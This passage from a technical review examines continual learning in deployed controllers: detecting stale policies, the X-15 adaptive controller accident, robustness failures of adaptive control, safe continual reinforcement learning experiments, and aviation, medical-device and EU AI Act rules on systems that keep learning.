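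They start from the idea that the world is too complex for any controller to represent fully. Whatever policy the controller settles on, any of the four sources of change described at the start can lead to situations that the policy handles badly. The controller can tell from the rewards how well it is doing in those situations. If it ignores them, it performs worse than it could, so the best controller never stops learning. Behdin and colleagues add that this can hold even in a stationary environment. They cite 2007 work by Sutton and colleagues in which the learner's readings did not fully identify the state, so a learner that kept tracking recent conditions did better than one that settled.

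The conclusion depends on having a learning algorithm that improves the policy. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that whether a problem calls for continual learning depends on which policies and learning rules are available. If the only available rule behaved like the standard PPO that ruined the simulated ant's walk on an unchanging floor, the best controller would be one that stopped learning before its policy got worse. Continued learning also requires exploration and staff to monitor it, and it makes estimates noisier.

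Their practical advice is more cautious than their thesis. They tell engineers to invest in continual learning if the system receives ongoing feedback, its performance degrades without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. Puffer meets the first condition, but its 2019 trial showed no sign of the second, so by this checklist Fugu's designers were justified in leaving it alone.

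Behdin and colleagues accept that scheduled retraining can be a form of adaptation, but they say people usually decide when and how to retrain, whereas a continual learner could decide for itself. They think this matters most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where there is always more to gain, as in trading stocks. Their own example, Cursor's Tab, is a borderline case by that standard. Cursor's engineers built the cycle that collects the data and releases each new version, so it resembles very frequent retraining.

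The retraining interval matters more when performance declines faster. If performance falls steadily by $d$ per day and each retraining restores it fully, the average loss from retraining every $R$ days is $dR/2$. For a policy that loses 1% in 30 days, the average loss is 0.5% with monthly retraining, 0.017% with daily retraining and 0.0014% with an update every two hours. For a heat exchanger that clogs over months, updating more than once a day gains almost nothing. A ride-hailing market can change within an evening, so yesterday's values may already be wrong.

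Others object that rewards may be missing or late. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which engineers can measure thoroughly in a factory but receives only occasional feedback in a home. A failing sensor can also corrupt what the controller learns. They respond by limiting their claim to rewards that the operator can trust. When a reward is late, a controller can sometimes learn from the change in estimated value from one situation to the next, as Lyft's does when a driver moves to a new area. When there is no reward at all, they accept that there is nothing to learn from. Composer's invalid commands are a further difficulty, because the reward in that case was plentiful and quick but still taught the wrong behaviour.

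The third objection is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before launch and know that the same policy will stay in use. Behdin and colleagues reply that the test results become less useful as the world changes, and the policy then either degrades or needs human attention. They recommend testing throughout deployment, as Lyft did with its switchback experiments, and keeping a fallback policy ready. These measures make continued learning more manageable, but it still takes considerable effort. Lyft's test of one version of its algorithm ran for a month in every region.

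### Finding out that a policy is out of date

The simplest alarm is a minimum performance score, below which engineers retrain the policy. It can go off when the policy is fine, because a heatwave raises a cooling plant's energy use however good its policy is. It can also miss a policy that needs retraining, because a score can improve for other reasons, as Fugu's did while the policy stayed the same.

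More specific checks help. Luo and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with what engineers expected, such as how energy use would change if the chilled water were half a degree Fahrenheit warmer. They also checked the sensors. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe. The plant's records showed a gap between the two readings, and the gap changed abruptly when someone recalibrated the sensors.

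Where no such check exists, an operator can run a statistical test on the logged data to find out whether the same action in the same situation has begun to produce different results. For a cooling plant, the operator would compare energy use at similar temperatures, loads and settings before and after a possible changepoint. Comparing average rewards is not enough, because a change in the weather or the policy may also have shifted them. To find the changepoint and rule out chance, the operator can compare the real record with shuffled versions of it, as Context Q-learning does.

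Suppose comparable hours average 300 kilowatts before the changepoint and 315 after it, with 40 hours on each side and a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts. If the hours are independent, the standard error of the difference is $20\sqrt{2/40}$, or 4.5 kilowatts. A difference of 3.4 standard errors would be strong evidence of a change if the date had been fixed in advance. But neighbouring hours tend to be similar. If 40 hours carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard error doubles to 8.9 and the difference shrinks to 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Shuffling whole days instead of single hours preserves the similarity within each day, but still gives misleading results if conditions persist from one day to the next.

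Even a real change may not require a new policy. If a dirty heat exchanger raises energy use by 5% at every setting, the best setting stays the same. A more useful test compares the estimated long-run value of each action before and after the change, and checks whether the best action is different. Running this test on longer and longer stretches of recent data can also indicate how far back the records are still safe to train on. This is a better way to choose training data than using a fixed window of 14 days or the plant's whole history.

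However, the records must include enough variation in the settings to compare them. In the cooling plants, the old rules had used nearly the same settings all along, so some of the networks trained on that history predicted energy use from the other readings alone. No statistical test on those records could have shown whether a different setting had become better.

There is even less published evidence of fixed policies failing in service. Luo and colleagues describe fouling and sensor drift but do not measure how much either would have reduced a frozen policy's performance. Lyft and Cursor published no comparison with a frozen version. Behdin and colleagues show a policy's performance declining over time, but only on the simulated pendulum. Puffer compared old versions with a new one and found no loss in performance. Most of these accounts come from the teams that built the systems, and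 a company has little reason to report that it retrained or withdrew a controller.

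## Safety and approval of controllers that keep learning

Each time a deployed controller learns, a new version replaces the one that passed its tests. At Lyft, the driver values kept changing even during the tests. Whoever approves such a controller would therefore have to judge the learning rule and every version it might produce.

Exploration adds a second difficulty. A traffic signal that makes a decision every 45 seconds and acts at random 5% of the time makes 96 random decisions a day. Most of these do little harm at a junction, but a random command to an aircraft's tail could be fatal. Sensor faults are a third difficulty. A faulty sensor misleads a fixed policy only while the fault lasts, but a learner can build the error into its policy and keep it after the sensor is repaired.

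Control engineers have dealt with the first and third of these problems since the 1950s in the field of adaptive control. Adaptive controllers adjust their settings during operation, usually without random exploration.

### One adaptive loop

Model reference adaptive control compares a machine with a simulated ideal, the reference model, and adjusts the controller until the two respond alike. Hussain (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control*, sets out the standard equations. In a simple case, let $x$ be the rate at which an aircraft's nose rises and $r$ the rate the pilot commands:

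$$\begin{aligned}\text{aircraft:}\quad &\dot x = a x + u\\ \text{reference model:}\quad &\dot x_m = -3x_m+3r\\ \text{controller:}\quad &u=\theta x+3r\\ \text{adjustment:}\quad &\dot\theta=-\gamma\,x\,e,\qquad e=x-x_m\end{aligned}$$

A dot means a rate of change, $u$ is the control input, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. The designer does not know $a$, which depends on the aircraft's speed and the air density.

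Suppose $a=-1$ and $\theta=-2$. The aircraft then follows $\dot x=-3x+3r$, like the reference model. If $a$ rises to 1 and $\theta$ stays the same, the equation becomes $\dot x=-x+3r$, and the nose eventually rises three times as fast as the pilot asked. With adaptation, $\theta$ starts to fall as soon as $x$ exceeds $x_m$. When $x=1.5$, $x_m=1$ and $\gamma=1$, $\theta$ falls at a rate of 0.75 per second. Under a steady nonzero command, $\theta$ settles at −4, and the aircraft matches the reference model again.

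A short calculation proves that the loop is stable. Define

$$V=\tfrac12 e^2+\tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(\theta+4)^2$$

which combines the tracking error with the error in $\theta$. The equations give $\dot V=-3e^2$, so $V$ can never increase. But the proof assumes that $a$ stays at its new value, that the sensor is exact and that the aircraft obeys the first equation with no further delays.

### The loss of the X-15

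The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which was cruder than the loop above. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the controller compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model but adjusted only its gain, which is how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point, so engineers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely in advance.

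The controller flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and reached 354,200 feet. It damped unwanted motion better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft during re-entry, when air density changed fastest. But it relied on oscillation to set its gain, and electrical noise resembled oscillation and drove the gain down. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

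On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to a motor in a wing-tip experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions. One minute after launch, the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, but ground control kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel. One of the instruments Adams was using could show either of two quantities, and his control inputs suggest that he misread which one it was showing. The aircraft went into a spin.

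Adams came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to loads from these oscillations, which the controller was known to be prone to at high gain. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

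The controller therefore helped to destroy the aircraft, but it did not start the chain of events. An Edwards Air Force Base photo caption, *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report that blames a "non-robust adaptive controller". That explanation leaves out the arcing motor, the display and the decisions on the ground. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. That record is hard to interpret without knowing how many such vehicles have flown.

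In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky claim that a modern adaptive controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The old controller lost the simulated aircraft, while their new design recovered. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the oscillation, but not Adams's recovery from the spin. It also left out the misleading display and the pilot who could misread it. The result is good evidence that the new design handles a weakened control surface better, but it cannot show that Adams would have survived.

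### How small delays defeated the proofs

By 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive schemes were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. Real machines always have extra lag that the model omits, for example in their actuators.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They simulated a simple plant with an additional lag that the controller's designer had ignored. The extra dynamics were well damped and died out about 15 times as fast as the plant's main response, so an engineer might reasonably have left them out. Even so, a standard adaptive scheme became unstable in four of these five runs:

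| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | Stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Slow drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error. The slow drift in the last two runs is more troubling, because a disturbance at any frequency can cause it and the output can look normal for a long time.

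The aircraft loop shows how. Suppose that the pilot commands nothing, so $r=0$ and $x_m=0$, and the sensor always reads slightly high. The controller works with the reading $y$ instead of the true $x$. The error is then also $y$, and the adjustment rule becomes

$$\dot\theta=-\gamma y^2$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so $\theta$ can only fall. In the ideal loop, this would do no harm. But with $a=1$ and the extra lag from Rohrs and colleagues' plant, the loop becomes unstable once $\theta$ falls below about −26. If $\gamma=1$ and the sensor is off by 0.5, $\theta$ takes about six hours to fall that far from its correct value of −4. With half the sensor error, it takes about a day. In both cases, the controller would pass a one-hour acceptance test.

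Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence because instability could result "with high probability". The 1985 version of the paper, which has the same title, is slightly milder and notes that sufficiently varied low-frequency commands can counteract the drift. It still recommends these algorithms only where a known stable backup or another safety net is available.

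### Robust adaptive control

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Åström described two remedies already used in practical systems. A controller can add small test signals when the ordinary commands carry too little information, or it can stop adapting until they carry more.

Another remedy, projection, keeps each adjustable setting within limits chosen in advance. If the designer requires $\theta$ to stay between −10 and −2, the drift in the example stops at −10, well short of instability. The limits also restrict how much change the controller can handle. If $a$ rose to 12, no permitted value of $\theta$ could stabilise the aircraft.

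Limits on the controller's settings are not enough to prove that the whole loop is safe, so Hussain adds a condition on how strongly the neglected dynamics respond at each frequency. When this condition holds and the settings start within their limits, all signals in the loop stay bounded from any initial state of the plant. The designer can also calculate how much neglected dynamics the loop will tolerate. This matters for approval because the usual safety margins for flight controllers, gain margin and phase margin, are not defined while a controller is adapting.

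The guarantee covers linear plants whose states the controller can measure and whose dynamics are unknown but constant. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, addresses the same class. A plant that changes and then stays constant also fits if enough time passes before the next change. The theorem does not cover continual drift, although drift is one of the main reasons for wanting an adaptive controller. Bounded signals also do not ensure safety, since an aircraft can break up while its motions are still finite.

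Deep reinforcement learning is further from meeting these conditions because a neural network may have tens of thousands of weights, and nobody knows a safe range for each. The adaptive loop changes one number in a known equation, so its designer can work out which values are dangerous.

### Keeping constraints while learning new tasks

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether existing methods can learn new conditions, retain old skills and respect a safety limit at the same time. They used three simulated robots:

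- A two-legged "cheetah" had to run without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it lost a leg or had one restored.
- A four-legged "ant" had a limit of 2.62 metres per second and lost its front or back pair of legs.
- A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping a coffee mug in its way. Each task lasted 2 million steps.

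They compared eight algorithms, with five runs each. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits the expected safety cost of each policy update. CPPO-PID adjusts the penalty for violations automatically. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) guards against catastrophic forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss on current task}+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

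Here $\theta_i$ is a current weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after an earlier task, $F_i$ estimates its importance to that task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. For the cheetah, each step over the speed limit costs 1, and for the arm, the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. These are some of the average results, in which lower forgetting and cost are better:

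| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

PPO with EWC was built to retain skills and did little to stay within the speed limit. CPO kept to the limit much better but forgot more than twice as much. Safe EWC retained skills and kept to the limit well with the cheetah, but with the arm it completed only 14% of its tasks. Its good safety score with the arm is weak evidence of safe skill, because an arm that barely moves towards a button is unlikely to knock over a mug.

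The results in Coursey and colleagues' paper only partly support the basic tension it describes between safety and remembering. On the cheetah, CPPO-PID kept its cost low and forgot no more than plain PPO. On the ant, most methods forgot little, partly because they were still improving when the experiment ended. The clearest conflict was between safety and completing the arm's tasks, but those results varied widely, and the standard deviation of PPO's cost was more than twice its average.

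More worryingly, CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm's task switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug was the same. It jumped again when the button task returned. The learner had not kept the safety rule separate from what it learned about each task, so the rule did not carry over when the task changed.

Coursey and colleagues also tested applying Safe EWC's cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward. They suggest that the penalty was too weak, but the reported averages and standard deviations are identical to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty, so the penalty seems to have had no effect. This could happen if the training procedure treated the measured cost as a constant, because a constant does not change the direction of any weight update.

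The experiments were also easier than many deployments because the designers told the learner when each task changed and limited only its average cost, which allowed individual violations. Coursey and colleagues leave open how to handle limits that a controller must never break, such as those of a rocket engine.

### Treating rapid change as a hazard

A learner may be able to adapt to a new context and still cause an accident before it finishes. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes treating a situation as unsafe when the environment may change faster than the learner can safely follow. The method has four steps:

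1. A neural network summarises recent events as a point in an abstract space of contexts, and another forecasts where that point will soon be.
2. The distance between the two points is the adaptation demand, $A$.
3. Training records show how large a shift the learner has previously recovered from within a set time. This gives its capacity, $C$.
4. If $\rho=A/C$ exceeds 1, the controller lowers the risk it will accept from $\tau_0$ to $\tau_0-\lambda(\rho-1)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it reacts. A shield then replaces any action above the new limit with a safer one.

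Suppose the capacity is 0.5 and the forecast shift is 0.8, so $\rho=1.6$. With $\tau_0=0.30$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the risk limit falls to 0.18. A lane change with an estimated risk of 0.25 would normally go ahead, but the shield now blocks it.

Tomashevskiy tested the idea on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, with traffic that switched between patterns. One version used the ratio only in the shield, and another also used it to penalise risky actions during learning. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten runs:

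| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Shield and learning penalty | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Both versions reduced violations, but the experiment provides little evidence about recovery from a change. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so a pattern lasted two steps on average. The "first 1,000 steps after a switch" therefore contained about 500 further switches. This also explains why the ordinary learner's first two figures are almost the same.

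The experiment also does not include a shield with a constant risk limit for comparison, so the benefit may come from shielding in general rather than from measuring adjustment speed. Tomashevskiy does not fully report driving performance, and a car that waited too long to merge could score well on safety. The capacity estimate counts only shifts from which the learner recovered. If the learner recovered from one large shift and failed after nine others of the same size, the estimate would include only the success.

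The principle could still help an approver focus on whether a controller can adapt before something goes wrong, rather than whether it can adapt eventually. If it can't adapt in time, the principle calls for a cautious fallback. To use the principle in an approval, an engineer would need evidence that the forecast and the capacity estimate remain reliable in contexts missing from the training data.

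### What the rules say

Rules can ban learning in operation, leave it out of scope, or allow it with extra duties. The main European and American texts on AI in aviation, medical devices and high-risk products contain no general ban on it.

The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them, which excludes controllers that keep learning. A company seeking to certify an aircraft controller that learns in flight would have no agreed method to follow, which could deter it almost as much as a ban. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, and "learning" systems, which continue to change, as separate assurance problems. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, not a binding rule.

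US law normally requires a new review when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, it has also allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further submission. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Like projection in adaptive control, the plan sets limits in advance. This suits scheduled retraining with a fixed set of tests better than open-ended learning, whose results nobody can list beforehand.

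The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The high-risk category includes safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it could cover some of the controllers discussed here. The Act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law.

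These texts cannot have caused the general practice of fixing policies, because the practice is older. Noaeen and colleagues' review of traffic signal research covers work up to March 2020, and Padakandla described the stationary assumption as usual in the same year. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA observed that the AI devices it had cleared typically had "locked" algorithms, and it proposed change plans to allow algorithms that were not locked. In that case, the rule came after the practice and loosened an older constraint.

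Older approval rules may have had more influence. A manufacturer that needs a new review for each significant change has a good reason to lock its algorithm, and aircraft certification has long depended on testing a known design. The X-15 could fly an adaptive controller in 1961 because it was a research aircraft. But approval rules cannot explain why the Puffer team left old versions of Fugu running for years, or why most simulated traffic signals stop learning before they are tested, since neither needed a regulator's approval.
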